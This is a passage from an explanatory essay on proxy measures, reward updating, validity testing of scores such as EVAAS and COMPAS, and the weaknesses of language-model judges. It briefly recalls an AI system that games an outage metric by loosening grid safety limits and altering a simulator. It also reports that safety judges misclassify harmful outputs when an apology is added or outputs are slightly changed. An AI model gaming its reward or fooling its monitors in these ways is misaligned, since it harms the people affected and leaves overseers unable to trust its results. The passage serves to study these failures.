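Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system leaves every unrewarded attribute unchanged, a suitable reward for the others will track true value exactly. The designer doesn't have to say how much each unrewarded attribute is worth. But the system must still recognise a large and partly unknown set of attributes and avoid affecting them, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult. The rule also forbids worthwhile trade-offs. In the example, moving 20 units from *a* to *b* would raise the value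 from 13.84 to 14.14, but the system may not change *b*.

Rubric designers can try something similar by adding criteria for what an answer must not do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combined its groups of criteria with failure clauses, which cancel a group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The physicians' score rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and the model earned more rubric points than with ordinary rubric training. However, somebody had to think of each kind of failure in advance. Asking a language model to find the flaws may not help much. When Aich and colleagues gave a leading model rubrics with either one known flaw or none, it answered correctly 57% of the time and recognised only 18% of the flawless rubrics.

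**Updating the proxy.** A designer can also change the reward as the world changes. At *a* = 70 and *b* = 30, another unit of budget would add about 0.06 to the value if spent on *a* and 0.09 if spent on *b*. The designer should therefore start rewarding *b*, and stop the system when *a* and *b* are both 50, where the two gains are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly rewarding whichever attribute currently matters most guarantees improvement until the leading attributes matter equally.

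The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The system must not waste resources, so it may reduce an unrewarded attribute only to raise a rewarded one. Without this assumption, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and it must not interfere with their ability to change its reward.

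The main attraction of this approach is that people may find it easier to notice something valuable disappearing than to list everything valuable beforehand. But they can miss damage that is hard to see, just as human reviewers can miss errors in research done by AI. In the power grid example, somebody would have to notice the loosened safety limits before the blackout, while the outage count was falling and the altered simulator showed no problems.

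## Testing a measure, and acting without a good one

People are more likely to find a measure's faults if they test it before a system optimises it. Social scientists have a standard set of tests for this, and the scores that many American school districts give their teachers are a good example to try them on. Jacobs and Wallach describe a widely used scoring system called EVAAS, which estimates a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' results on standardised tests. In simplified form, its model is:

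student's result = average for that subject, grade and year + effects of present and past teachers + error

The system treats every teacher as average until there is evidence otherwise. It also assumes that nothing about a student except their teachers systematically affects the result. The tests below can check assumptions like these.

### Six tests of a measure

| Test | Data that go in | Result that counts against the measure | What a pass leaves open |
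|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat measurement | Two scores for each teacher, from different students | Teachers' scores change a lot | Both scores may contain the same mistake |
| Content validity | A written definition of good teaching, the exam questions, and experts' opinions of both | The questions miss an important part of the definition | Whether other people accept the definition |
| Convergent validity | The scores and another measure of teaching, such as classroom observation | The two measures disagree | Both measures may share a flaw |
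| Discriminant validity | The scores and something they should not measure, such as family income | The scores follow income as closely as they follow other measures of teaching | Unwanted influences that nobody tested |
| Predictive validity | The scores and a later outcome, such as how students do two years on | The scores don't predict the outcome | Whether the outcome reflects good teaching |
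| Consequential validity | Evidence of what people do once the scores matter | Teachers drop whatever the exam leaves out | Later or unrecorded effects, and which effects are acceptable |

A program can trivially pass a repeat test if someone runs it again on the same data. For example, polygenic risk scores estimate a person's risk of disease from many genetic variants, and the same code always returns the same score for the same data. But *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which scores derived from people of European ancestry were on average several times more accurate for Europeans than for people of African ancestry.

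Scoring the same teachers with different students is a stricter test. If the two sets of scores are equally accurate, have independent errors, and correlate at 0.36, neither set can correlate above 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with the teachers' true effectiveness.

Coston and colleagues suggest checking content validity by asking decision makers what they would ask an oracle who knew the future, then comparing those questions with the outcomes on record. Child welfare staff might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Their data may show only whether anyone reports the family again within six months. People are more likely to report poor families and families of colour than other families at the same level of risk.

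Convergent tests depend on the quality of the second measure. If classroom observers already know a school's exam results, their ratings may agree with EVAAS for that reason alone. Discriminant tests can be hard to pass, even for measures of established concepts. Psychologists have struggled to show that tests of social intelligence measure something other than mental alertness, because scores on the two kinds of test correlate highly.

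Coston and colleagues also describe a predictive test of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk that a county will remove a child from home. Researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, and argued that removal was therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. This counts in the tool's favour, because the tool was scoring the risk of removal rather than injury. But neglect can do great harm without causing an injury, so the result doesn't show how well the tool detects neglect.

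Tests of a measure's consequences have to continue after people start using it. Jacobs notes that educational researchers use the term "washback" for effects such as teaching to the test. EVAAS scores could be fairly accurate in their first year and become misleading once teachers start using art lessons for exam practice. A pilot would catch this only if it lasted long enough for teachers to change their behaviour.

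### Testing what an algorithm predicts without seeing its target

Researchers have usually checked discriminant validity by comparing correlations, with no agreed rule for how large a difference is enough. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, replaces this with a statistical test. Suppose a law school wants to admit applicants who will succeed. It cannot observe success directly, but it has three reasonable proxies: first-year grades, final grades, and whether a student passes the bar exam. Coston calls these permissible proxies. Race and gender are impermissible proxies, which the algorithm should not predict in place of success.

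The null hypothesis is that the algorithm predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as it predicts the permissible ones. The school can claim discriminant validity only if the data count strongly against this. The reasoning resembles that of a placebo trial, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none. The test has five steps:

1. Collect the algorithm's scores for people whose records it was not trained on, along with their grades, bar results, race and gender.
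2. Use part of these data to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome, including race. This step is called calibration.
3. For everyone else, calculate how wrong each probability was. One measure is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 93% gives 0.07.
4. Rank the four losses for each person from smallest to largest, and average the rank of the impermissible proxy. If the algorithm predicted all four equally well, the average would be about 2.5.
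5. Shuffle the losses within each person many times to see what averages chance produces. The algorithm passes if the real average is higher than nearly all of these.

If there is only one permissible proxy, a standard test of paired differences replaces the ranking.

None of these steps uses the intended target, but the test assumes that the permissible proxies reflect success better than race does. It also allows for some correlation between race and success, which unequal schooling could produce, because the algorithm fails only if it predicts race about as well as it predicts the permissible proxies, or better. Passing is evidence against one particular fault, while failing is inconclusive because there may have been too little data to detect a real difference.

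Coston applied the test to records of law school applicants. An ordinary model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. But it failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide information about race, also failed for race.

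Calibration does not fully keep differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, although Coston says it does. In these data, 93% of people are white. Suppose a score contained no information. Calibration would give everyone a 93% probability of being white and roughly a 50% probability of having above-average grades. For every white person, the loss would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades, so race would rank ahead of both grade measures for 93% of people, and the uninformative score would fail the test for race.

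There is separate evidence that the ordinary model did pick up race. Its AUC, which base rates do not affect in this way, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is weaker. Before calibration, both models passed for race. Coston explains the reversal by saying that calibration recovers information about race that the raw scores hide, but the base rates could also produce it. Measuring how much a score improves each prediction over the base rate alone would help separate the two explanations.

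The average rank can also hide a failure. If race ranked third out of four for everyone, its average rank of 3 would pass, even though the algorithm predicted race better than it predicted one of the permissible proxies.

Coston also tested the COMPAS risk scores, with rearrest as the permissible proxy. The scores failed when the impermissible proxy was being under 25. Base rates may have contributed again, since fewer than a third of even the highest-scoring quarter of defendants were under 25. The scores narrowly failed for race. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the null hypothesis were true, was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025. Even a clear pass would not have shown that rearrest is a good proxy for crime.

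When a team's model keeps failing, Coston advises the team to go back to how it defined the problem rather than adjust the model until it passes. If someone tries 20 useless variants and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team that plans to try several models should therefore list them all in advance and use a stricter threshold for each.

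### Language models as judges

A language model that grades other models' answers is also a measure, so the same tests apply to it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted these judges before testing them properly. Early studies mainly tested convergent validity, reporting how closely a judge's scores correlated with human ratings.

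A high correlation shows that the judge can stand in for those raters on similar material, but not that the raters measured what the researchers intended. Suppose people's ratings depend equally on an answer's quality and its length, and the two are unrelated. A judge that only counted words would have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings and none with quality.

Human ratings of text are often a poor standard for other reasons. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of such ratings that found inconsistent definitions and vague instructions. They also examined how researchers validate judges with SummEval, a popular collection of summaries rated by people. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency, meaning how grammatical and well written the individual sentences were, from 1 to 5. One later study gave its judge a different definition and a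 scale from 1 to 3. Another used the original definition but added a scale from 1 to 100, and a third gave no definition. A correlation between these judges and the original raters is hard to interpret because they did not all follow the same instructions.

Judges have also done badly on other tests. Some changed their preference on repeat tests when researchers swapped the order of two answers. In tests of discriminant validity, judges confused fluency with relevance, and adding an apology to an unsafe request could make a safety judge classify it as harmless. In one study, small changes to harmful outputs made safety judges misclassify up to 100% of them. Judges also tend to score answers from their own model family higher, so their scores are a worse guide to how a model will perform elsewhere.

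Contested concepts such as hate speech raise a problem of content validity. Language models tend to agree with each other more than people do, but this agreement is not necessarily a sign of quality. If people disagree because they have different reasonable views of what is hateful, a uniform set of labels leaves those views out. For consequential validity, Chehbouni and colleagues consider the effects of widespread use, including lost income for crowdworkers and the energy large models consume.

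Newer judges may make fewer mistakes, as the stronger judge did in the experiments on rubric training. Developers can easily test for some of these mistakes by padding an answer, adding an apology or reversing the order of a pair, then checking whether the score changes even though the substance has not. But a better model cannot fix ratings based on a definition that the raters never shared.

### Whether validation would have approved a harmful proxy

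Adebamowo and colleagues argue that conventional tests of a measure are not enough. They say a standard evaluation of construct or predictive validity would have approved the algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for health need, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. They argue that such an evaluation establishes whether a measure captures its stated construct, but that someone must also ask whether that construct is the ethically appropriate target. Their broader standard, representational veracity, concerns whether data represent people accurately and responsibly at the time of use as well as at collection.

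The objection is right if the evaluators' construct is use of care. If their construct is need, the tests could reveal the problem, but the evaluators could easily miss it. In the earlier invented example, each unit of need led to $100 of spending in group A and $70 in group B. The correlation between need and spending is 0.93 across both groups, which looks like excellent convergent validity, and 1 within each group. Yet the programme gave group A four times as many places as group B.

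Evaluators would find the fault by comparing the needs of people with equal spending, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal scores. They would also find it by asking two of the review questions that Adebamowo and colleagues propose: whether the proxy tracks the construct in every population (convergent validity), and whether it could reflect access to care instead (discriminant validity).

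Considering consequential validity addresses more of the objection. Jacobs acknowledges that it is not obviously part of validity, partly because it sounds like a moral judgement. But she cites an argument by Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, that how people define a measure changes how they use it, and so changes the world they measure. If a hospital labels its cost scores "health need", for example, staff may start to think of patients who cost little as healthy. Testing the consequences would include working out, before the programme began, who would get places and how sick they were.

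Adebamowo and colleagues do not discuss consequential validity, so in the case of medical costs their objection applies to validation that leaves out consequences, which may well be common. Even when validation includes consequences, someone must decide which ones are unacceptable. A hospital that cared only about its budget might look at who got the places and still approve the algorithm.

Their standard also covers whether the permission people gave for their data extends to the new use, and whether the affected communities can contest that use. A test of consequences could miss both. For example, a score might benefit every patient and still rely on records they provided for a different purpose. Adebamowo and colleagues would require whoever proposes the use to justify it, and would have reviewers match their response to the fault. Reviewers might accept a narrower claim, ask for better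 documentation, or reject a clinical tool known to fail in the population it is meant for.

### What to do when no measure passes

A team that finds no valid measure can report several indicators without combining them, which avoids arbitrary weights. The main drawback is that the indicators may not settle a decision. *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* (Sahlgren, 2023) argues that a fairness metric can guide a choice only if it has a threshold for what is permissible, and that using several metrics also requires a rule for trade-offs. Suppose one model makes errors in 10% of cases, with a gap of three percentage points between groups, and another makes errors in 20% of cases, with a gap of two points. A team following a rule that always puts the gap first would choose the second model, doubling the errors to narrow the gap by one point. Without a rule, whoever chooses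 has to weigh the two privately, and nobody can check the weights.

The team can instead settle on a definition for one stated use. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a publicly owned railway considering software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job. The railway's evaluators start with practical questions, such as whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework. They turn these into defined constructs, then list what they need to observe in actual use, such as whether recruiters simply pick the top-ranked candidates.

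A definition this specific may not suit another job or employer, so the railway gives up easy comparisons with other organisations. It also has to pay for skills that many organisations lack. The case is only an illustration, so it does not show that the process leads to better decisions. One step in the process makes a question vaguer by replacing "who benefits and who absorbs new risks?" with the construct "fairness and equity", which somebody would still have to define.

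Holmes and colleagues also want the people affected by the criteria to help choose them. These people often know about informal workarounds and time pressure that no document mentions. If several definitions are defensible, involving these people also gives the final choice a stronger claim to legitimacy. They may still disagree, so somebody needs a way to decide between the definitions.

The main drawback of participation is the time it takes to do properly, which makes a superficial version tempting. Adebamowo and colleagues warn that token consultations and lists of community groups are easy to produce but are poor evidence of real influence. Better evidence would be an occasion when participants changed or blocked a measure.

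A team can also adopt a provisional measure and set a date to review it. This is slower than updating a reward during training. Adebamowo and colleagues recommend it for categories such as race and ancestry, whose meaning can differ between places and change over time. They also describe how researchers improved a measure of severity by training a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. The new measure accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than the standard grades that radiologists assign.

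The main drawback of revising a measure is that old and new results are no longer comparable. If a hospital changes how it measures severity and the average rises, the patients may be sicker, or the new measure may score the same patients higher. Calculating both measures for a year would help show which explanation is right, but it costs more. Setting the review date in advance makes it harder to change a measure just because the latest results are unwelcome.

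**Leaving the decision to people.** Human decision makers can take account of facts that no variable records, but they are inconsistent. Suppose two officials each independently approve 70% of borderline applications. They will disagree about 42% of them (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the result often depends on which official decides. If panels of three decide by majority vote, two panels will still disagree about 34%, and each decision takes three times as much work. Panels also don't correct a prejudice that all their members share.

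In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that officials may never have to state what they are trying to achieve. They still argue that institutions should not replace human judgement with predictions by default. A program trained on past human decisions would be more consistent but would repeat the biases in those decisions.

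**Not automating.** Wang and colleagues consider predictive optimisation illegitimate unless its developers can show that it is not harmful. They use the term for systems, such as COMPAS, that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. The term does not cover a program that grades essays by imitating past graders, because that program does not predict a future outcome.

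Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, selected eight applications, and found at least partial evidence of seven problems in each. These include poor proxies, people gaming the system, and the difficulty of predicting social outcomes. Another is that a proper appeals process uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. The eight applications do not show how common these problems are, because the researchers chose especially consequential ones.

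To show how the problems combine, they imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model partly on speeding violations. Their data include nobody under 16. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail cannot appeal effectively because nobody can explain the decision to them.

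An institution that decides against prediction can use written rules instead of individual judgement. A welfare office, for example, might help every household with an income below a set level and at least a set number of members. Such rules are easier to explain and plan around, but they can be crude, officials rarely test whether they work, and interest groups can lobby to include their own members. Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test the rules, and that simple formulas people can work out by hand have matched the accuracy of machine learning on a range of tasks. But a formula based on a flawed proxy would keep the flaw.

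The main downside of not automating is that the existing process continues, with its own errors. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes most sense when people can't opt out of a decision and mistakes are hard to reverse, as with detention before trial. Demanding a system without serious flaws makes less sense when the current process is clearly worse. In the hospital study, for example, rejecting every prediction could have left many of the sickest patients without extra care.
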